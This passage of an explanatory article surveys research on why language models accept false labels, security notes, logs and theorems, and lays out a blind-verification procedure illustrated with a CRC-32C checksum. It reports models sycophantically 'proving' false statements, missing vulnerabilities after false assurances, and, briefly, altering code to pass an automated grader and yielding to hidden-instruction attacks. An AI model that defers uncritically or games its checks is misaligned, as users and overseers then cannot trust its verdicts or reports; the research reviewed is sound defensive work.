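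Luna also rejected a correct run of the same task because it relied on the log. The task required version 1.36.8 of a software package, but a corrupted log entry had replaced the output showing the version number. Luna treated the missing number as proof that the agent had used the wrong version. Terra accepted other evidence of the version and checked the answer against the files themselves.

Using a stronger model didn't prevent every such mistake. On a database-recovery task, both Luna and Terra accepted a failed attempt as correct by checking it against the database the agent itself had repaired.

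Sun and colleagues chose the tasks in these examples because Luna was known to have made errors on them, so the examples don't show how often the problem occurs. In a broader test of 36 tasks where some of an agent's five runs had passed and others had failed, the system ranked a passing run first, or tied for first, on 30. Checks that relied on the agent's own results caused two of the six misses. When Luna scored the text of the logs instead, it succeeded on only 24 tasks.

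The system did better when it tested the agent's work on new inputs. One agent had written a fast program for a matrix calculation that passed the benchmark's official tests. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program broke a condition stated in the task.

### Solving the problem again

A checker that solves the problem itself doesn't have to trust the log, but its own mistakes can lead it to reject correct work. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. They found that the models tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they were judging.

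In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, and either of the two in the colour Alice moved will work, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. GPT-4o rejected a solution with this answer. Its reasoning required Bob to return the exact ball Alice had moved, which would give a probability of 1/6, but it gave the answer as 1/5.

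On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrong rejections contained a mistake of this kind. When a problem has few possible answers, such mistakes can make a checker less accurate than guessing. Suppose the right answer is A, the other options are B and C, and the checker treats B as correct. It rejects every correct solution and accepts the wrong solutions that end in B. If B and C are equally common, it judges none of the correct solutions and half of the wrong ones accurately, an average of 25%, while guessing would average 50%. Zhou and colleagues think this explains why some models scored below 50% on hard multiple-choice reasoning problems.

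A model that checks a solution without solving the problem itself can miss errors, because a wrong solution can be internally consistent. Weak models' errors often included contradictions or bad arithmetic, which are easy to notice. Stronger models were more likely to miss a case early on and then reason correctly from there. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

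Zhou and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-72B two other prompts, one telling it to solve each maths problem before judging the solution and the other telling it to grade the solution step by step. With both prompts, it still had more trouble recognising correct solutions when the problems were hard and catching errors when strong models made them. They used this comparison to see whether their findings depended on the prompt's wording, not to find the more accurate method.

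The "solve first" prompt already contained the solution under review, so the model could pick up a mistake from it while supposedly working alone. A fairer comparison would use a blind pass, in which the model solves the problem in one session without seeing the solution, then looks at the solution in another. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would solve more of these problems correctly.

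### False statements presented as theorems

Sometimes the model's task is to prove the supplied claim, which may be false because, for example, a mathematician copied a theorem incorrectly. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) measured how often models produce a purported proof of a false theorem.

The researchers collected more than 600 problems from 2025 maths competitions. GPT-5-mini used the known solution to write a false but believable version of each. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the wording and discarded versions that made no sense or were too obviously false, which left 504 false statements. For example, one original problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the false version is to prove that it has none. Another is to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon,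 and the false version is to show that this difference is 40.

Petrov and colleagues counted an answer as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and tried to prove the false statement. They didn't count answers that called the statement false or that proved the original theorem instead. GPT-5-mini sorted the answers and agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

| Model | Original problems solved | False statements "proved" |
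|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 29.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 51.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 48.4% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.4% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4 | 46.8% | 43.4% |
| o4-mini | 43.8% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.5% | 55.6% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 32.3% | 56.3% |

Models that solved more of the original problems usually accepted fewer false statements, but DeepSeek V3.1 was a clear exception.

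These rates overstate deference, because a model may also accept a false statement when the maths is too hard for it. To see how much this mattered, the researchers divided the proof problems by whether a model had proved the original. GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false versions when it had failed on the original and 21.5% when it had succeeded. The 21.5% is better evidence of deference, since GPT-5 could handle those problems. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two rates were almost the same, at 43.2% and 42.4%.

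The request itself may also contribute, because an instruction to prove a claim implies that the claim is true. A student in an exam would probably assume so too.

In another test, the researchers asked each model to invent a theorem, replaced its reply with a false statement from the benchmark, and asked for a proof. The models accepted false statements at rates up to 15.6 points higher than in the ordinary test. This fits the suspicion that an analyst's model might accept its own earlier guesses at function names, although here the researchers had planted the claim.

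### Remedies for false proofs

The simplest remedy, an instruction to check that the problem was correct before solving it, lowered DeepSeek V3.1's rate by 34 points, to about 36%. Most of the improvement came from answers that proved the correct theorem without pointing out the mistake. A user who reads such an answer quickly could still think the model had proved her version.

Other remedies in Petrov and colleagues' study had smaller effects:

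- Qwen3-4B's rate fell by 12.5 points when it repeatedly checked and revised its own answer, and by 5.4 points when it wrote four answers and picked the best.
- Asking models to state their confidence barely helped. The best result came from having Qwen3-235B answer 16 times and choosing the answer with the lowest confidence, which lowered its rate by 6.4 points.
- Training Qwen3-4B mainly on examples of false statements and good responses to them lowered its rate from 55.6% to 51.0%.

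Models have become much better at maths since then, but the problem remains. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad. It also introduces BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false statements based on research papers from February to April 2026, and finds that models still often claim to prove false statements.

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, tried a different kind of training. They used 3,026 pairs of statements from research papers, each with a true statement and a false variant, and rewarded a small DeepSeek model for labelling them correctly. They then tested it on 200 true and 200 false statements that it hadn't seen:

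| | False statements rejected | True statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 38.5% |
| After training | 79.0% | 51.5% |

Before training, the model couldn't tell true statements from false ones, and it often ran out of space without giving a verdict. Training helped it distinguish them but also made it reject more than half of the true statements. If 50 out of 1,000 statements were false, it would reject about 40 of the false ones and about 490 of the true ones.

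The model's score for disproving false statements in a BrokenArXiv set rose from 40% to 87%. Cheng and colleagues give this gain little weight because the set, like Thornton's collection of vulnerable programs, has no sound items that the model could wrongly reject. The model's score on the set's sycophancy test rose only from 14.6% to 19.5%, which could be due to chance.

### Scores, logs and statements compared

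A grader usually doesn't need an earlier score, so leaving it out is an easy precaution, unless the person who gave the score knew something that the text doesn't show. A log is harder to leave out because it may be the only evidence of which commands an agent ran or which software version it used. Including the log causes a problem when the checker also accepts its results as correct, as Luna did with the ranking. A user who wants a statement proved has to include it, but she can ask whether it is true instead of asking for a proof.

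The three inputs also give a checker different chances of finding a mistake. A score comes with no reasons to examine. A log usually contains steps that the checker can run again, though this takes time. A false theorem contains everything needed to refute it, but finding the refutation may be as hard as solving the original problem.

The studies can't show which input misleads models most. The Infobip researchers compared answers with and without the earlier label, whereas the ranking example is a single case. *BrokenMath* didn't also present its false statements neutrally, so its rates combine deference with ordinary mathematical failure. Giving a model each statement twice, once as a theorem to prove and once as a claim that might be false, would help separate the two.

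## Why models defer, and what their developers ask of them

The experiments differ in who supplied the false claim, what a model needed to do to check it, and what went wrong. These are the main cases:

| False claim | Who supplied it | Could the model check it from the input? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name from an unrelated program | The programmer, as far as the model knew | Yes, by reading the code | Changed answer |
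| `attraction` for a repelling force | The developer, through a string table | Yes, from the formulas | Repeated name |
| SAFE or VULNERABLE | An unnamed automated analysis | Partly, since the model saw only one function | Changed verdict |
| "Checked before this access (line 12)" | A static analyser | Yes, at the cited line | Missed check, sometimes a changed verdict |
| A wrong ranking in a log | The agent that did the work | Only by repeating the calculation | Missed check |
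| A false theorem | The user | Yes, but refuting it could be hard | Missed check |

Models accepted some claims that were very easy to check, such as the note about line 12, so the difficulty of checking can't alone explain deference. A habit of agreeing with users can't explain all of it either, because the user stated the claim directly only in the last row.

There are four main explanations for why models defer, and more than one can be true at once. The first is that names usually match what code does, so models learn to rely on them. The second is that training rewards agreement. The third is that models stop looking for a problem once they read a reassuring claim. The fourth is that models treat some tasks as a matter of preserving a source.

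### Names are usually right

Programmers write repetitive code, so statistical models can predict it. Researchers call this the naturalness hypothesis. Names help models predict code because most names fit the code around them. Shen and colleagues suggest that models therefore learn to rely heavily on names, but they call this a hypothesis because they studied only the models' outputs.

A small calculation shows why following names could pay off in training. Suppose that names are right 98% of the time, that a model's own reading of the code is right 90% of the time, and that the two go wrong independently. On a yes-or-no question, they can disagree in two ways:

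- the name is right and the reading is wrong: 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098
- the name is wrong and the reading is right: 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018

When the name and the model's reading disagree, the name is right about 84% of the time (0.098 out of 0.116), so the model should follow it. If the model's reading were right 99.5% of the time, the name would be right in only about 20% of disagreements.

If this explanation is right, names should matter most when code is hard to read. That fits the type-inference test, where wrong names made little difference because nearby lines determined the answer. It also fits the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, which corrected wrong names in readable JavaScript but kept them in obfuscated code. People rely on similar shortcuts. Shen and colleagues cite research in which programmers recognised code by familiar features, called beacons, and formed a false first impression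 when the beacons were misleading.

Shen and colleagues found direct evidence that training affects how much a model relies on names. They retrained small models on code with placeholder names, then asked them to summarise code with donor names. CodeBERT's score rose from 9.8 to 13.8 and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's from 12.3 to 16.0, while their scores on code with its original names fell by 1.0 and 1.5 points respectively. The experiment doesn't show how the models came to rely on names.

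The explanation works less well for static-analysis notes. Assurances and alarms came from the same tool, which the prompt described as reliable, yet models disputed alarms more often. Perhaps models have also learned that alarms are often wrong, since developers have complained about false ones for years. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check notes, it rejected many true alarms but almost no true assurances. That fits this idea, but nobody has traced the scepticism to the training data.

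It also can't easily explain why Opus 4.6 wrote a correct comment next to a wrong name. If the model had misread the formula because of the name, the comment should have been wrong too.

### Training that rewards agreement

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on people's judgements of its answers. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model can learn to agree. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed human preference data and found that people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

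In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

There is less evidence about technical claims. Shahriar and colleagues cite earlier research which found that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on human feedback, two common forms of this later training, caused cognitive biases. But they tested only finished models, as did Liu and Gao, so neither study shows how much this training added to deference. A better test would be to give a model the same false notes before and after this training.

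Petrov and colleagues trained a small model on good responses to false theorems, but it still "proved" such theorems only slightly less often than before. Better or longer training might have a larger effect.

If models deferred mainly because training taught them to agree, they should follow users more than other sources and accept alarms as readily as assurances. The evidence on users is mixed. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the user had more influence than a neutral third party but less than a trustworthy source. The evidence on alarms goes against this explanation, since false alarms tended to move models' verdicts in the opposite direction.

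*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* also fits poorly with the explanation that models defer to be agreeable. When the user asked Opus 4.6 to verify the names, the agreeable response would have been to find and correct the wrong ones, but they stayed in the code in all nine runs.

Liu and Gao mention a version of the idea that fits their results better. A model trained to agree may more readily accept a statement that reduces its work, such as an assurance that leaves it less to check, than an alarm that gives it more to do.

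### A reassuring claim ends the search

Liu and Gao's explanation is that an alarm prompts the model to look for a missing check, while an assurance gives it a reason to move on. They compare this to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated aids. A pilot might follow a wrong instruction from a cockpit system, or miss a fault because the system gave no warning.

The researchers' preliminary experiments suggest that models can read the code well enough but weigh the evidence badly. In one experiment, deepseek-chat explained step by step what short Python programs would output. They checked 337 of its claims about the programs' structure and found no mistakes.

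In the other, the model audited 30 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. It judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with facts from the analyser. When Liu and Gao turned those facts into a checklist, it got only 5 or 6 right, because it called more functions safe after working through the list. The sample is small, but completing the checklist seems to have had much the same effect as an assurance that the code was safe.

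This explanation predicts that a model will catch more false assurances when checking is its only task, and deepseek-chat did. However, printing the cited line next to each note didn't help during an audit. The model no longer had to look elsewhere for the contradiction, so it must also have failed to compare the note with the code beside it.

The explanation also doesn't cover every alarm, since the word VULNERABLE made most models flag more of both the repaired and the vulnerable functions. This may be because the word, unlike a note about line 13, doesn't give the model a place to look.

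How suspicious a claim looks may also matter. Liu and Gao cite an attack in which carefully written descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. Blunter attempts could backfire by prompting closer scrutiny. Liu and Gao suggest that models examine anything that looks like an attempt to change their verdict, and a warning looks more like such an attempt than a quiet assurance does.

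They also considered whether models simply follow notes that agree with their first impression, but dropped the idea because irrelevant changes to the prompt flipped about as many verdicts. A borderline verdict can change whenever the prompt does, so a flip after a false note doesn't prove that the note caused it.

None of this explains the errors with function names, because a name such as `even_odd_count` suggests a wrong meaning to the model rather than suggesting that something is safe.

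### Some tasks call for preserving a source

Guzmán Lorenzo suspected that Opus 4.6 treats deobfuscation as a kind of translation. That would explain how a wrong name could appear beside a correct description. It would also explain why the model kept absurd names such as `combustion`, which is hard to account for if models keep names only because they seem plausible.

The model should then choose better names if the task changes, and it did when he asked for a new program. He also found that Opus 4.6 kept shortened constants, such as 6.283 for 2π, even in readable code, adding the note "~2pi" without restoring the missing digits. Keeping the number is reasonable in a faithful reconstruction, because changing it would slightly change the program's results.

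Preservation can't be the whole explanation, though, because Opus 4.6 replaced the entire engineering vocabulary and corrected wrong names in readable code. Difficulty reading the obfuscated code may have made it rely more on the names, as the calculation above would predict. Preservation also explains little about changed verdicts, since an auditor who reads SAFE has no source text to preserve.

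### Do stronger models defer less?

More capable models sometimes defer less, but not reliably. Among the models that Petrov and colleagues tested, those that solved more maths problems usually accepted fewer false theorems. In Face/Off, GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the large models, had the most trouble choosing between the correct description and the one suggested by donor names.

A model's capability did not reliably predict how much it deferred to earlier security verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed them much more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. In Liu and Gao's tests, false assurances misled qwen3.7-max about as much as the lighter qwen3.7-flash, and misled kimi-k3 more than the older kimi-k2.6.

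Using a stronger model should reduce deference most when the model defers because it has difficulty reading the code, and less when it could refute the claim but doesn't try.

Reasoning also has mixed effects. In Liu and Gao's tests, false assurances lowered detection for one DeepSeek model when it ran without reasoning, but not when it ran with reasoning. This may not be a real improvement, because reasoning also made the model flag more code in general. With no notes, it called 69% of the functions vulnerable with reasoning and 36% without.

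The reasoning version also disputed false assurances half as often in its answers. Deepseek-v4-pro, a larger reasoning model, disputed them in 7% of its answers. Reasoning may therefore have made these models more likely to question code without making them more likely to question notes. Both used a low reasoning setting, and their reasoning may have included some doubts that their final answers left out.

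Le and colleagues found that misleading names also lowered the accuracy of two small reasoning models, so reasoning didn't prevent deference in those models either. None of these experiments included Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came out in September 2026.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Since the February 2025 edition, it has told models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. It also says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and that a model should point out major concerns the user may have missed.

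OpenAI also tells its models that, by default, instructions in files and tool outputs have no authority. This rule helps protect against hidden commands, but a model could follow it perfectly and still accept a false note about line 12.

Anthropic sets out similar principles in a document it calls Claude's constitution. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), Claude's later training aims to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour matches the values in that document. In the constitution's January 2026 edition, Anthropic asks Claude to give honest opinions and to speak up when a plan seems mistaken, while respecting the user's final decision.

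Under Anthropic's more specific guidance on tools, Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty. This is sensible, since an assistant shouldn't doubt every compiler message, but the guidance doesn't specify how hard Claude should look for such evidence. In Liu and Gao's example, the evidence was in the prompt, but a model had to compare the note with line 12 to notice it.

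### What the honesty tests measure

Anthropic tests several kinds of honesty before it releases a model. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model look for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including lying, flattery and agreeing too readily. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on all but one of them, dodging questions on sensitive political or social topics.

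Another test, MASK, measures whether a model will say something it believes is false when pressured by a user or by its instructions. Sonnet 5.5 stuck to its beliefs more often than Opus 5.5 but less often than Sonnet 5. This test can miss deference to labels, because a model that believes a false label isn't lying when it repeats the label.

Other tests cover different problems:

- In a test of made-up facts, Claude answers questions from memory, with no supplied claim to accept or reject.
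- In a test of hidden changes, Claude summarises sessions in which it had altered code to get past an automated grader. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the changes 96.2% of the time, but this measures candour about its own work.
- In a test of hidden instructions, attackers who had up to 15 tries got through to Claude Haiku 4.5 in 83.2% of cases, but to Haiku 5.5 in only 7.1%. Resisting commands doesn't show that a model will question false claims.

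Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers some behaviour closer to technical deference. Opus 4.8 was much less likely than earlier Claude models to leave flawed code unreported. Anthropic also tested whether it accepted false premises, reported flawed results uncritically or investigated lazily. Anthropic separately gave five examples where the model fell short of human researchers, and classified two of them as skipping a check that would have taken little effort.

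These tests are relevant, but a good overall score on honesty or diligence can't show how much a label changed an answer. To measure that, Anthropic would need to give the model the same code with a true label, a false label and no label, as researchers have done for security notes. It would also need to separate reassuring claims from alarming ones, since models can treat them very differently.

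### When deference is reasonable

Users often have information the model lacks. A developer may know that every caller checks a length, or that a server expects a setting called `attraction` even though the name is wrong. If the model corrects her anyway, it can waste her time or break a working program.

Supplied judgements can also make a model more accurate. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) gave models human reference scores for research papers and measured how the models' own scores changed. Accuracy improved in every setup, and the models corrected 69 of the 150 scores that had been too high or too low.

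When the researchers supplied each score from 1 to 4, the model's final score matched it 32% of the time, so the models didn't simply copy the scores. A model that ignored the supplied scores and always gave a paper the same score in that range would have matched 25% of the time. But the gain in accuracy came from supplied scores that were right by design, so it doesn't show that the models could tell good advice from bad.

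Challenging claims does more harm when more of them are true and when the model is worse at checking them. If 5 out of 100 supplied assurances were false, deepseek-chat would catch about 4 of them and wrongly reject about 2 of the true ones. This estimate uses the rates it achieved when Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim. That is a good trade if a missed vulnerability would do serious damage.

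The same effort would not be worthwhile for concerns. If 5 out of 100 concerns were false, deepseek-chat would again catch about 4 but would wrongly reject about 43 true ones. A user would then spend much of her time defending true concerns.

When a model can't tell from the code whether a claim is true, it can use the claim without presenting it as verified. It might write, "This is safe if every caller checks the length." The developer can ignore the condition if she knows it holds, and other readers can see what to check.

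## How to check a supplied label or analysis

An analyst who receives code with names, notes and verdicts attached can check them in five steps, either by hand or with a language model's help:

1. List the supplied claims and where each one came from.
2. Make a blind pass: examine the code with neutral names and without the claims, and write down what it does.
3. Turn each claim into a prediction that could fail.
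4. Test the prediction by running the code or doing a calculation.
5. Record the refuted claims beside the confirmed ones.

No published study appears to test the whole procedure, and support for the individual steps is uneven:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| List claims and origins | One experiment on models, otherwise reasoning |
| Blind pass | Experiments on models, mostly outside code, and practice in forensic science |
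| Prediction that can fail | Reasoning, and one small study of a formal version |
| Test | Single cases with models, and ordinary engineering practice |
| Record refuted claims | One experiment on two models, with a clear gain for one |

Suppose the analyst is studying the software of a small network device and finds this function in her working file:

```
uint32_t crc32(const uint8_t *data, size_t n) {
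    uint32_t c = 0xFFFFFFFF;
    while (n--) {
        c ^= *data++;
        for (int i = 0; i < 8; i++)
            c = (c >> 1) ^ ((c & 1) ? 0x82F63B78 : 0);
    }
    return ~c;
}
```

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is a number that a program computes from data to detect accidental damage later. ZIP files use a version called CRC-32. The analyst wants to send the device her own messages, so she plans to compute their checksums with the CRC-32 function in a standard library. The device would reject her messages because it uses a different check, CRC-32C.

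### List the claims and their origins

Sources that agree may all come from one guess. For example, a model might guess the name `crc32`, and a colleague who reads the name might add the comment "standard ZIP checksum, protects against tampering". Last month's report might then list the checksum as CRC-32 because its author copied the comment.

The best evidence for this step is Santos-Grueiro's experiment with analysis tools, where counting records with a shared origin only once stopped every false claim and kept every true one. But listing the origins doesn't help by itself. Similarly, printing the cited line next to each note didn't help in Liu and Gao's tests.

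The analyst should also separate claims that merely happen to appear together. The comment about tampering contains one claim about which checksum the function computes and another about what the checksum achieves. The second claim would be false even if the function did compute CRC-32, because anyone who changes a message can compute a new checksum for it.

Someone who can't check every claim should start with the reassuring ones, because Liu and Gao advise treating a tool's guarantees as the riskiest part of its output.

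### Read the code without the claims

For the blind pass, the analyst copies the function, renames it `func0`, and gives its parameters and variables neutral names. She removes the comments and leaves out the old report, but keeps the constants and the names of outside functions. Then she opens a new session with a model and asks what `func0` computes.

The wording of the question matters because "Is this CRC-32?" would reveal the label. *MARCH* (2026) describes a way to avoid this when checking answers based on documents. One model role writes an answer, another breaks it into question-answer pairs, and a checker answers the questions without seeing the original answer. If this method were applied to Liu and Gao's false note about line 12, the question would be "Which values can `pps_id` have at line 13?" rather than "Does line 12 rule out negative values?"

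Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026), in *B-CARE*, tested directly whether hiding a label helps a model to check it. Their task was stance detection, which means deciding whether a text supports, opposes or takes no clear side on a subject such as vaccines. Three models labelled 5,206 texts. Llama 3.3 70B then scored the evidence for each possible label from 0 to 3, and the researchers calculated how likely the original label was to be wrong:

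risk = highest score for any other label − score for the original label

If Llama scores a text 3 for "against" and 1 for "in favour", and the first model labelled it "in favour", the risk is 2. The researchers judged the method by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher risk than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| What Llama did | Average AUROC |
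|---|---|
| Saw the label and judged whether it was right | 0.638 |
| Saw the label and scored the evidence for every option | 0.710 |
| Scored the evidence for every option without seeing the label | 0.735 |

Hiding the label helped in all 12 combinations of dataset and model, though in five of them the difference could be due to chance. Asking about every option, rather than whether the label was right, made about three times as much difference as hiding the label. An analyst who can't hide a label can still ask a model what evidence supports each of several possible readings of the code.

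Hiding the label helped only a little in practice. Reviewing the riskiest 20% of labels would catch 41% of the mistakes if the risk scores were made without seeing the label, and 39% if they were made with it visible. The first models' own confidence in their labels did almost as well, with an average AUROC of 0.719. Judging opinions in short texts is also very different from reading machine code. In Liu and Gao's test, the closest one on code, a first verdict without notes made true notes more useful but did little against false assurances.

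Reviewing work in a new session may help less than people expect. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews in a new session, given only the finished work, had an average F1 score of 28.6%. A second review in the session that had produced the work scored 21.7%, but a single review in that session scored 27.1%, and its difference from the new-session score could be due to chance. Song left out one of the three runs of that single review after finding that its records might not be raw model output. Had that run been included, the difference would have been statistically significant. In every condition the model missed more than 70% of the errors.

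A new session removes the conversation but leaves any labels in the file, so the analyst has to rename those too.

She should write down the blind result before she looks at the label again, so that she can't quietly adjust it. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) describes a strict version for models that grade other models' answers. It records a digital fingerprint of each judge's scores before the judge learns who wrote the answers, so any later change would show. Revealing who wrote them barely affected scores on factual questions but had a significant effect on politically sensitive ones. A judge might also recognise an author by style. Code can similarly reveal a hidden label, for example through an error message that contains the old function name. For one function, a saved note with the blind result is enough.

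A blind reader of `func0` can see that it starts from 0xFFFFFFFF, processes each byte one bit at a time and inverts the final value. Many 32-bit CRCs work this way, and the constant 0x82F63B78 suggests CRC-32C. But constants can mislead, as they misled several agents about the cipher in the GATTA puzzle. A model could also name CRC-32 because it is more familiar.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

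Forensic examiners face a similar difficulty with fingerprints. An examiner who has studied a suspect's print may start to see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene, then count them as evidence of a match. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, the FBI wrongly matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, official investigators found that this kind of circular reasoning had contributed to the error.

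The remedy is linear sequential unmasking. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it, the examiner studies the print from the scene and records its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's print. She may then revise her first analysis only within limits, and she must document any changes.

An expanded version also covers necessary background information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that the examiner should begin with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For code, a sensible order would be the code, then the results of running it, then notes about particular lines, and finally bare verdicts such as SAFE.

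There is plenty of evidence that examiners need some protection from bias. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. The paper also describes fingerprint examiners who dropped their own earlier matches after hearing that a previous evaluation had been mistaken.

Scores from software can mislead people as well. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. They judged a face more similar when they believed the software had found it similar, although the researchers had assigned those scores at random. In that task, 74% of participants picked someone as the perpetrator, though all the candidates were presumably innocent.

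These results show that context biases people's judgement, but they don't measure how well sequential unmasking prevents that bias. The method can also be hard to apply. *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it is still unclear how investigators could use the expanded version at a crime scene.

A blind pass is easier to arrange with a language model than with a person. A fingerprint examiner who has seen the suspect's print can't forget it, so the laboratory needs a second examiner or strict control over what the first one sees first. A new model session is easy to open and starts without the label in its context. But it runs the same model, which may make the same mistakes.

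### Why a blind reader's agreement counts for more

A short calculation shows what an analyst loses when the reader sees the label first. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that labels are right 90% of the time and that a reader agrees with 90% of the right ones. A blind reader also agrees with 20% of the wrong labels, because she happens to make the same mistake. A reader who has seen the label agrees with 70% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 labels, this gives:

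| | Blind reader | Reader who saw the label |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with right labels (of 900) | 810 | 810 |
| Agrees with wrong labels (of 100) | 20 | 70 |
| Agreed labels that are right | 810/830 = 97.6% | 810/880 = 92.0% |

Each label had a 90% chance of being right before anyone checked it. Agreement from the reader who saw the label raises that chance by only 2 percentage points.

Seeing the label would probably make a reader agree with more of the correct labels too. Even if she agreed with 97% of them, her agreement would raise confidence in a label to only 92.6%.

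The blind reader also disputes 80 of the 100 wrong labels, while the other reader disputes 30. Each reader disputes 90 correct labels too. Even for the blind reader, only 80 of the 170 disputed labels are wrong, which is fewer than half. The analyst should treat a disagreement as a reason to run a test, not as proof that the label is wrong.

A second blind reader helps a lot if her mistakes are unrelated to the first reader's. With the same rates, both would agree with 729 right labels and only 4 wrong ones, which raises confidence in the labels they agree with from 97.6% to 99.5%. If she always makes the same mistakes as the first reader, confidence doesn't rise. Two language models probably fall somewhere in between, as GPT-4.1 and the older classifier did in the Infobip study, where they shared many mistakes.

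### Evidence that doesn't share the label's mistakes

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) proposes a scale for ways of checking a model's work, based on where the standard of correctness comes from. A check counts as objective evidence only if it doesn't tend to go wrong in the same cases as the system it checks. A second language model makes errors in the same way as the first, so Yin calls it external but not independent. Running a program, doing an exact symbolic calculation or taking a physical measurement can provide objective evidence.

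This rule makes more sense for deciding when a claim still needs testing than for judging how useful a second model is. If one model named the function `crc32` and another agrees, someone still needs to compare the function with CRC-32. But the rule understates how useful a second model can be. Llama ranked other models' mistakes much better than chance in Sabbaghan and Caragea's tests, so its errors can't have matched theirs completely.

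Running the code doesn't guarantee an independent check. If an analyst asks a model to write a test for `crc32`, and the model runs the function and copies its output into the test as the expected value, the test will pass even if the function is wrong. The expected value has to come from a source other than the function, such as a published specification.

Yin encountered a related problem with a checker for maths problems. The checker got all 42 of its own test cases right, but the language model being tested chose which sub-problems to send it, and some of those sub-problems were wrong. The same can happen if a model chooses which claims about a program to test.

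Yin also distinguishes a record that somebody authorised an action from evidence that the result was correct. If the analyst finds the approval behind the label "approved by the security team", she knows that the team approved the code but not that the code is safe.

### Turn the label into a prediction

"This function computes a checksum" is so vague that almost no result would refute it. A useful prediction names an input and the output that should follow. RevEng, which publishes an online catalogue of CRC algorithms, gives each algorithm a check value, its result for the nine characters "123456789". RevEng also lists the polynomial, a constant that determines how the algorithm mixes the bits:

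| | CRC-32 | CRC-32C |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 0x04C11DB7 | 0x1EDC6F41 |
| Polynomial with its bits reversed | 0xEDB88320 | 0x82F63B78 |
| Result for "123456789" | 0xCBF43926 | 0xE3069283 |

The middle row isn't in RevEng's catalogue, but anyone can work it out by reversing the order of the 32 bits. Docs.rs' *crc_catalog/algorithm.rs*, part of a programming library, has small examples. The three-bit polynomial 0x3 is 011 in binary, and its reversed form is 110, or 0x6. Code that shifts bits to the right, as this function does, uses the reversed form.

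If the label is correct, the function should therefore return 0xCBF43926 for "123456789". The analyst runs it and gets 0xE3069283, which is the check value for CRC-32C. Both the constant and the output contradict the label.

The name `crc32` is accurate if it means any 32-bit CRC, but that reading doesn't help the analyst choose a library function. Most programmers would take it to mean the version in the middle column, for which RevEng lists plain "CRC-32" as another name. Writing down a prediction forces the analyst to decide which meaning she is relying on.

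She should also make sure that the test can tell the difference by running it on the library's own CRC-32 function, which should give 0xCBF43926. If it doesn't, the fault is in the test. Yin gives an example of a check that couldn't fail. In NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for screening what a model reads and writes, Yin switched on a fact-checking option without enabling the component that does the checking. No error appeared, and contradictory statements passed in all 30 trials.

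### What one matching test would leave unproved

Suppose the function had returned 0xCBF43926 after all. A function with random 32-bit outputs would do that about once in 4.3 billion tries, so coincidence isn't a serious worry. Several other things could still be wrong:

- The function might mishandle bytes above 127, a common slip when code treats bytes as signed numbers. All nine test characters have codes below 128. RevEng lists further examples that include high bytes. For F2 01 83, CRC-32 should give 0x24AB9D77.
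- It might fail on empty input, or on data that arrives in several pieces.
- The program might alter the result before sending it, or never call this function at all, like the decoy in the Jormungandr puzzle.

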